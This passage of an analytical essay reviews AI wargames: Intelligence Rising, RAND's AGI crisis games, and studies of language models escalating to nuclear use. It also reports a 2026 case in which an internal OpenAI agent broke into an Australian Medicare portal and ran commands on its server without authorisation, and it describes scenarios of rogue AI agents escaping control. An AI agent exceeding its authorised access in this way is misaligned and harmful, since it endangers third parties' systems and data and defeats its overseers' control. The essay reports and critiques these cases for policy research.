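This matters most for the conclusions about China. Players tended to portray the Chinese government as steady and careful about safety, and the facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of China winning a race, especially if an agreement protected Western states' independence. The games are weak evidence for this change of view because they mainly show how Western players imagine that government. Bloomfield had the same worry about Americans playing Soviets. The facilitators also noticed that Americans struggled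 to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve even less confidence.

There is little sign that the game has changed policy. The list of 43 games includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but no group identified as a government, although three are listed as "other". Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, does list government AI policy teams among its clients in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the three facilitators, told Axios in March 2025 that he would like to bring the game to officials in Washington (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025).

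The game may have reached more people through film. The charity helped design and adjudicate a series of games with an AI consultancy to support a documentary. A film with the game's name, almost certainly that documentary, premiered in Copenhagen in March 2026. According to CPH:DOX's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), the festival's page on the film, the players include the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States. They may be closer to real decision-makers than most of the earlier players were, but they knew an audience would watch them.

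### A forecast the players cannot question

The technology tree builds a forecast into the rules. Players can decide how hard to pursue transformative AI, but they can't discover that it is impossible, that it takes fifty years, or that safety research does not help. The game therefore can't provide evidence on those questions.

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to consider that AI might advance quickly, and they wanted transformative AI to arrive while the political world was still familiar. The second reason resembles Barringer and Whaley's advice on scenarios set in the future. In 2019 Avin and colleagues called the fast pace a bias and said they pointed it out in every debrief. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the pace was surprisingly accurate.

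That is a success for the forecast, although the people who made it are also judging it. It does not validate what the players did, because the tree can be accurate even if the rules for governments are unrealistic. In a game of six turns, a government takes twelve actions in twelve years. The designers imposed this limit because leaders have limited attention, but real governments have thousands of officials working at the same time. How far governments fall behind therefore depends on both how fast technology advances in the tree and how many actions governments get. Until someone varies the two separately, the finding that governments are too slow holds only for the game's particular combination of them.

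Other assumptions in the game have also become outdated, including which companies lead AI development. The game gave its company roles to large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that start-ups were producing the most innovative AI. By March 2025, teams could play OpenAI or DeepSeek, Axios reported. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta, as hard to include. This omission matters for arms control because an agreement among four teams cannot stop anyone from using a model that is already public.

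The first version of the rules also made researchers the scarce resource. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now think compute has become the dominant factor, and they created separate rules for it after a player asked. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border much more easily than they can control what researchers know. If a game treats compute as only part of "talent", players have little chance to try the kind of limit that Blue and Red had agreed on in the invented crisis.

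Real companies and governments have also departed from the roles they usually played in the game. The facilitators found that players portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion column hostile to the president, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and offered independent auditors permanent access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. The next day, President Trump was asked about slowing down and answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Companies in the games also pressed governments about safety while they raced, so Amodei's appeal alone does not show that any company slowed down. But his offer of permanent audits went further than most teams in the games had gone.

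## RAND's games about AGI, 2025 and 2026

In most of RAND's games about AGI, all the players advise the same government in a two-hour session, whereas Intelligence Rising has rival teams compete for several hours. RAND calls the series Infinite Potential and bases it on the "Day After" method. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios and logged more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of games.

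### How a session works

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the standard format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. They do not have to prepare. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of options that their staffs have supposedly drawn up. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Only some sessions then ask what the government could have done beforehand, although that step produced the most useful material in RAND's 1995 cyber exercise.

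The scenarios take place in the near future, and the world is the same as today's except for changes described in the briefing, much as Barringer and Whaley advised.

Smith and colleagues expect the US government to deal with AGI mainly by reacting to one incident after another, rather than by making policy in advance. To learn what would help in an incident, they ask of each session which issues the players had to judge, which capabilities they lacked, and which playbooks (plans for a particular kind of emergency) someone should write beforehand. Notetakers record the answers, including needs that the discussion only implied.

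### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran the Cyber Surprise scenario six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior officials. The newsletter Faster, Please! summarises the results in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*.

American intelligence has long had access to Chinese networks through weaknesses in their software. It learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair code. As LING MAO comes into use, the weaknesses disappear at unprecedented speed, and the Americans begin to lose their access.

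Over the following week, cyber attacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone networks. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

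Many players wanted aggressive countermeasures. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in power and thought this could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

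In RAND's 1995 exercise, players hesitated when they did not know who was attacking. The same uncertainty seems to have restrained players much less here, most likely because the Americans would have less access with each day they waited. The players also had an obvious target, because LING MAO was Chinese no matter who had launched the attacks. But the two exercises differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

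The "use-it-or-lose-it" argument arose because China was repairing its own software. This was a defensive step that any government is entitled to take, but it took away an American means of spying and sabotage. An agreement that banned only offensive AI systems would not address this source of tension.

Sabotage would be especially dangerous if LING MAO had escaped its operators' control. Washington would then need Beijing's help to contain it, and an attack on Chinese systems would make that help less likely. The players never faced this problem because nobody played China and the session ended after two turns. In Proud Prophet, Weinberger's use of 11 small nuclear shells also seemed to work until the Soviet side responded.

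The organisers of these sessions supply courses of action for the players to discuss, and we don't know whether sabotage was among them. If the players thought of it themselves, the results are stronger evidence of where such a crisis might lead than if they chose it from a list. It would also help to give some groups the same attacks but leave American access intact, to see whether they still lean towards sabotage.

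### The other scenarios

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the game, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so they also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

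Players in all four sessions wanted to set up a back channel to China before a crisis, so the two countries could discuss rogue AI. This is one of the more specific arms-control ideas from the series, and it would take fewer resources than most of the players' other requests. But the two sides in Proud Prophet had a hotline, and neither believed the other's messages. Officials on both sides would probably need some way to check what they were told.

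Smith and colleagues set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. Nothing like it happened then, but that does not count against the exercise, whose purpose Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a game about a race to AGI. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether such claims were believable. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those more worried about the danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

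Players who had read the same briefing disagreed about an agreement with China partly because they disagreed about AI. A different group could have reached a different majority view, and the players could not establish who was right in two hours of discussion.

Viral Uplift had the largest documented group of players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus that causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, but disagreed about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

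RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former officials, academics and law students, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

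RAND also concludes that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. The game could not establish this, because every player was a government adviser and nobody played the public. The claim may well be true, but researchers would need evidence about real audiences to show it.

A broader RAND report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula. The report is about preparing for a period when public trust, the economy and technical control of AI might all fail. Another RAND report, on what Europe would need in such crises, covers 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026 that were either held or set in Europe.

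RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on a different selection of 26 games. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as governments needed to spend more, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They could not resolve the conflict between keeping up with China and protecting stability at home. These are informed opinions about the economy, but they are no better as evidence of how many jobs AGI would destroy than the same people's answers to a questionnaire.

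| Report | Games | When played | Main findings or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 | Government needs to be able to check claims about AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | The response depends on who is responsible |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | Players lean towards sabotage despite poor intelligence |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | By April 2026 | Biological surveillance comes first |
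| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Attribution and federal-state coordination are too slow |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Preparing for several kinds of failure at once |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Preparations that Europe would need |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Job losses could overwhelm welfare and tax systems |

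The reports' game counts add up to 102, but some games are counted more than once, so the reports are not entirely separate evidence. Cyber Surprise has its own report and also appears in the one on loss of control. Business and Civil Society appears in both reports that cover 26 games, and the European games also overlap with the loss-of-control report.

### Tsunami

RAND has also made a game in which players act as national leaders managing the arrival of AGI. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes how players develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game is mainly about relations between states.

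In the two-hour sessions, the organisers decide what AI does and when, and the players respond on behalf of one government. In Tsunami, the players develop and use AGI themselves. This makes Tsunami better for studying how one country's choices might alarm another, and closer to what Schelling meant by a game. It also covers the years after AGI arrives, whereas Intelligence Rising usually ends once someone builds transformative AI. But because the players' choices shape events, two groups may face different problems, which makes their results harder to compare.

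RAND presents its findings partly as lessons about how to design such games. That seems the right aim for a first version, because no country has experienced the effects of AGI on economies and armies, so the designers had to invent them.

### What the repeated findings are worth

Throughout the series, players repeatedly concluded that the government should know more about advanced AI, identify attackers faster, work more closely with AI companies and allies, and have playbooks ready. The players ranged from junior analysts to former deputy secretaries, so these views are evidently shared beyond one small circle.

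But the format encourages most of these answers. RAND looks for missing capabilities and playbooks in every session, so its reports naturally list them. The designers made attribution uncertain in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, and players unsurprisingly asked for better attribution. Every scenario in the series is also meant to be an acute crisis. None of the reports describes a version in which existing agencies coped well, so nobody can tell whether players would still have asked for new powers in that case.

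The reports aren't independent of one another either. Gregory Smith co-wrote at least five of them, and RAND's staff write the scenarios, run the sessions and interpret the notes. In Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. They filled 11 of 12 in one session, while in another all 11 players were current or former government officials. Comparing those two sessions might have shown whether officials reason differently from analysts, but Smith and colleagues combined the results and had also changed the scenario slightly between sessions.

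Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions against the discussions. RAND describes the insights in its loss-of-control report as "derived from player feedback". For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and its researchers then reviewed the result. Such a tool can find repeated themes in 26 sets of notes much faster than a person can, but it may miss an objection that only one player raised, which could be the most valuable thing in the notes. Publishing anonymised notes would let other researchers check for omissions.

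The players also didn't have to pay for what they requested. Robot Insurgency alone produced seven main capabilities and five playbooks, including backups for essential services and ways to shut down selected machines across the country. John Pescatore's point about money, made about RAND's 1995 exercise, applies here too. Giving players a fixed budget would at least show which items they want most.

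Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency and may give players some of the capabilities they asked for, such as rapid attribution. If these capabilities were assigned to groups at random, the games could serve as a real experiment. Each session would count as one observation, because players in the same room influence one another. If four groups had rapid attribution and four did not, a difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all four groups of one kind chose an option and none of the other kind did. With 13 groups of each kind, a result of ten against four would just reach that level. RAND has already run far more than 26 games in total, so that many sessions would be feasible if it used a single scenario.

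RAND began most of this work on its own initiative and paid for it with gifts and income from its operations. Smith and colleagues list the donors as Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and the investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND's list for the loss-of-control report is almost the same, but it omits Tallinn and uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. RAND says it funded the reports on societal warfare and economic impacts from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and its investment fund.

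RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Several of them, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Their interests probably influence which questions get studied more than what the players say. Organisations with other concerns therefore have good reason to write some scenarios of their own.

### A real breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

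OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

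OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tips address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

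| Period | Length | Cause of the delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not found the breach | Closer monitoring of agents during tests |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had not told Australia | A legal deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news moved slowly through the government | A playbook for handling reports from AI companies |

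Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

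The breach supports the players' complaint that governments know too little about what AI companies are doing. The closest match is in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), where governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share. When RAND published the paper on 1 July, the agent had already entered the Medicare portal, but Australia would not know for another ten weeks. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

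The details match less closely. In RAND's games, government visibility often means knowing what a model can do, whereas Australia needed to know what a particular agent had done. Testing OpenAI's public models might not have helped, because this agent lacked their safeguards. A duty to report would not have shortened the first delay either, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

RAND's players also start with an advantage that Australia's ministers did not have, because an expert briefs them at the beginning. By then somebody has already noticed the crisis, passed on the news and called a meeting, so the game cannot show whether an important warning would sit unread in a public mailbox. To test that, the organisers could send a fictional report to a real agency, with its managers' permission, and measure how long it takes to reach a minister. Eligible Receiver exposed slow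 responses in the Pentagon in much the same way.

New institutions would not have been enough without a procedure for using them. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but it was among the offices that had to wait nine days. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, complained that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, she argues that tests should examine how agents achieve their goals as well as whether they succeed. Her proposal is more relevant to this breach than a general call for visibility, because the problem was the method the agent used to carry out a harmless task.

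The incident changed government plans quickly. In November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The government intends to introduce the law in 2027. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. The government's reaction fits Smith and colleagues' expectation that governments will make AI policy in response to incidents, but it doesn't show that the games influenced Australia's decision.

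### Who in government has used the games

Government officials have played these games. The participants in Robot Insurgency included serving political appointees, civil servants and military officers. Smith and colleagues invited people from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies.

The clearest documented use by governments is the set of exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Mila, a Canadian research institute, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a two-turn "Day After" exercise.

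Their government had publicly backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale cyber attacks. Restricting it meant admitting a mistake and hurting a company that the state had treated as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

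Officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted agreed thresholds. They also pointed out that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed important systems were to attacks using AI. These are probably the most useful results, because each government can check whether it has such thresholds and assessments without relying on the scenario. The suggestion that public funding and procurement could make developers share more is also sensible, but it would help less in a case like Australia's, where OpenAI was a foreign company and the government had not paid for the model.

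Senior officials played in these games, which is one of the conditions that seem to have helped Proud Prophet. Some of them may be able to change the plans they found wanting. But no government appears to have publicly credited a new law, agency or crisis plan to one of these games. If the European exercises had an effect, the first sign might be a written threshold for an AI emergency from the German, Dutch or French government.

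## AI models as players, 2024 to 2026

Schneider and her colleagues took two years to get 115 teams through their experiment on cyber weapons. A language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and the best players are the hardest to book. Chinese and Russian officials are harder still to recruit. (One of the three writers works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the government, so the article isn't disinterested.)

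### Eight nations and one model

Much of the later work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, copies of a single model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model wrote up the consequences. The researchers tested five models from 2023, ten times each, in three opening situations: an invasion, a cyber attack, and a "neutral" start with no incident.

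All the models built up their armed forces, and none reliably de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues gave each nation an escalation score, the sum of its actions weighted from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike. A higher score does not necessarily mean more violence. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent action but averaged 9.8, more than twice the score of Llama 2, which sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, and its many mild steps added up to more than Llama 2's few severe ones.

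The neutral scenario was also not entirely neutral, because the nations had conflicting goals. One nation wanted its historic borders back "by all available means". When the researchers removed the goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not change significantly, but they had already taken so few of these actions that the number could hardly drop.

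### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The two invented states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

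The models chose from 30 permitted moves. They saw a description of each move but not its value, which the program used for scoring.

| Kind of move | Number | Mildest and most extreme | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Symbolic restraint; complete surrender | −5 to −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Formal protest; all-out conventional war | 3 to 100 |
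| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | Saying that nuclear weapons are under consideration; a tactical strike on a military target | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear campaign | 4 | Strike on a base in the enemy's homeland; final warning before a strategic attack | 575 to 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and other cities | 1,000 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). No model chose any of the eight concessions. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two a random accident raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

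Payne's 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use may be a little too high. It counts any move with a value of 450 or more, and two of those moves are threats against cities. Accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games, could also turn a threat into a strike. But even a somewhat lower figure would be far above the rate Pauly found in the American games of 1958 to 1972, where players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games.

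Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the model was told that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

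The scoring rule also rewarded escalation. The side that made the higher-valued move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Against a major conventional offensive, worth 80, all-out conventional war gave a gap of 20 and a tactical nuclear strike gave a gap of 370. A side that made a concession almost always lost territory. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths, and a state that destroyed its rival's cities could still win unless the rival did the same on that turn. Refusing to make concessions was a reasonable way to play under these rules, so it reveals less about the models than it first appears to.

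### Training or the game?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce data about models and very little about human leaders. They hold that a wargame exists to show how people judge and argue under pressure, which a game without people cannot do. Reddie had previously used the game SIGNAL to study human players.

They also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats, resolve and deterrence and has much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and expressing their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar hypothesis in 2024 for others to test.

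*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay in War on the Rocks, offers another explanation. It describes a game in which models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, setting their own aims and describing their own moves. The crisis ended without war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. The two sides again found a way out after Red was given tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. The essay concludes that escalation may come from the objectives in the game rather than from the model. Each version was run only a few times, and the essay acknowledges that its game differed from Payne's in its free-form moves as well as its lack of set goals.

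*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of language models in open-ended wargames, which it describes as games where players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the results. The game in War on the Rocks was open-ended, so players could offer a joint patrol or a secret swap. Payne's players chose from a list that had no move for a bargain in which both sides give something up.

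In games with human players, such as SIGNAL and Proud Prophet, the rules and instructions probably caused much of the nuclear use. A model that escalates when told to win may be doing what many people would do in the same game.

Results depend on the model as well as the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, put multiple-choice questions to eight models. In 76 crisis scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers and GLM in 23 per cent. The questions were identical, so the difference must come from the models. The rate also varied with the state that a model was advising. Across all eight models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

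The language of the prompt can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins at once by launching them. Nine models played it in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Since nothing else varied, the difference must come from something the models had learned. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is an obvious possible cause, but nobody has shown that it is responsible.

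Jensen and colleagues also found that every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its crisis answers, whereas Payne reported it in 95 per cent of games. Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games included many decisions, about 31 on average, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's more alarming scenarios and his scoring rule, since models could win territory in his games but not by answering a single question.

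### How to separate the explanations

Developers of commercial models don't disclose what text they trained them on, so comparing more of these models won't settle the dispute. Researchers could instead take three copies of one open-weight model and train the first further on writing about deterrence and coercion, the second on an equal amount about de-escalation and ending wars, and the third on unrelated text. Each copy would then play the same crisis with and without an explicit goal for Red, and with either a list of moves or free-form moves, making 12 combinations. About 90 games of each would usually be enough to distinguish nuclear use in 50 per cent of games from nuclear use in 30 per cent, so the experiment would take just under 1,100 games.

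If Red's goal raised nuclear use by the same amount in all three copies, and the copies otherwise behaved alike, the explanation in War on the Rocks would look right. If the copy trained on coercion escalated more even without a goal, Panda and Reddie's explanation would look right. Perhaps the most likely result is that both matter, with the goal having its largest effect on the copy trained on the most text about threats. A null result for the training text would be hard to interpret, because a little extra training may not undo what a model learned originally.

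An easier first step would be to use Payne's published code to replay his games with a rule that players lose territory when they use nuclear weapons. People should also play a sample of the same games. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a goal increases nuclear use more among models than among people.

### Models beside human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison so far of human and AI players. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon to protect an aircraft carrier. They then learned that the weapon had gone wrong and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, and had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams playing the same game.

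The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is an easy test to pass with 48 human teams. Still, the oldest and weakest model matched people on the most actions. It was also the most likely to open fire on the Chinese boats, and became more likely to do so when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

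The simulated discussions were much less humanlike than the choices. The advisers spoke briefly and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should disagree. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to represent a particular general or a foreign cabinet.

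These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold better discussions. Payne's models kept track of their opponents' broken promises and bluffed, which went well beyond the polite agreement of the 2024 models. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so it is unclear whether newer models play more like people or are only better at the game.

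### Questions about agreements

Jensen and colleagues also wrote 25 arms-control scenarios in which a model advises a state whether to cooperate with an agreement. GLM advised against cooperating in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 advised cooperating slightly more often than not. A model's behaviour in the crisis scenarios was a poor predictor of its advice on arms control. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but advised against cooperating more often than five of the other seven.

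The two-way choice may have caused much of this reluctance. In a small follow-up, the researchers added a "None of the above" option that let the models write their own answer. The models used it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Real negotiators spend most of their time on conditions, so if a test leaves them out, a model that is willing to bargain could easily be counted as refusing.

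When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time, whichever country they were advising. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The scenarios do not re-create those states' decisions, but the near-unanimity suggests that the models were giving the respectable answer rather than reproducing how states weigh the question.

### Why more runs do not make a game realistic

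Running a game many times at least shows how an AI model usually behaves, whereas a single run is nearly worthless because the model's answers vary. When Jensen and colleagues put each crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Repeated runs with an AI model don't show how people behave. Suppose officials would go to war in 20 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and a model does so in 60 per cent. More runs would measure the model's rate more precisely, but as an estimate of what officials would do it would still be 40 points too high. War on the Rocks compares this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh a steak a hundred times and get the same wrong weight. Using several models helps to expose the quirks of each,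 but models trained on much the same text may share the same bias.

Automated games can cover many more versions of a crisis than human games, which helps researchers find the details that change the outcome. Someone still has to judge how likely each version is. To correct a model's bias, researchers also need human results from the same game, but for a crisis over advanced AI those results would themselves be unvalidated.

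The objection is weaker when wargames are used to study the models themselves. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but a president's advisers may still ask a model for options. An article in War on the Rocks therefore argues that wargames should study any decision-maker, human or machine. Panda and Reddie accept that research on models is worthwhile, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the experiments than about their value. The most useful game for this purpose would give human advisers the same system, instructions and documents that their government plans to give them.

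### Jobs that models can do

The case for using AI models to help prepare wargames is stronger than the case for having them play leaders. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players might ask, and look for contradictions before a game begins. CSIS says that designers tend to pick one worst case in which every choice leads to war, and that a model could help them write several different openings with the effort of writing one. Designers would still need to check that the openings differ in substance, since a model may repeat the same crisis and change only the names.

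AI models could also serve as practice opponents. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which people play with or against simulated characters. The first jointly designed game took place in April 2025. Such an opponent can surprise a player and exploit a careless move, which is enough for training. It would be risky to treat its moves as predictions of Beijing's, because simulated pacifists and sociopaths differed so little in Lamparth's study.

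At the US Army War College, a few seminars used language models in the 2025–26 academic year to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026). Students then spend less time on rules and waiting. But if the same model umpires every game, its assumptions affect every game, and a recurring result may only reflect those assumptions. That does little harm in a teaching game, but when a game is meant to produce findings, organisers should have a person or a different model adjudicate some of the same moves and publish how often the rulings differ.

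Models can also search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns, or for moments when players gave one reason and acted on another. Researchers would need to check the results against a sample of the original notes, as with the AI tool RAND used on its own.

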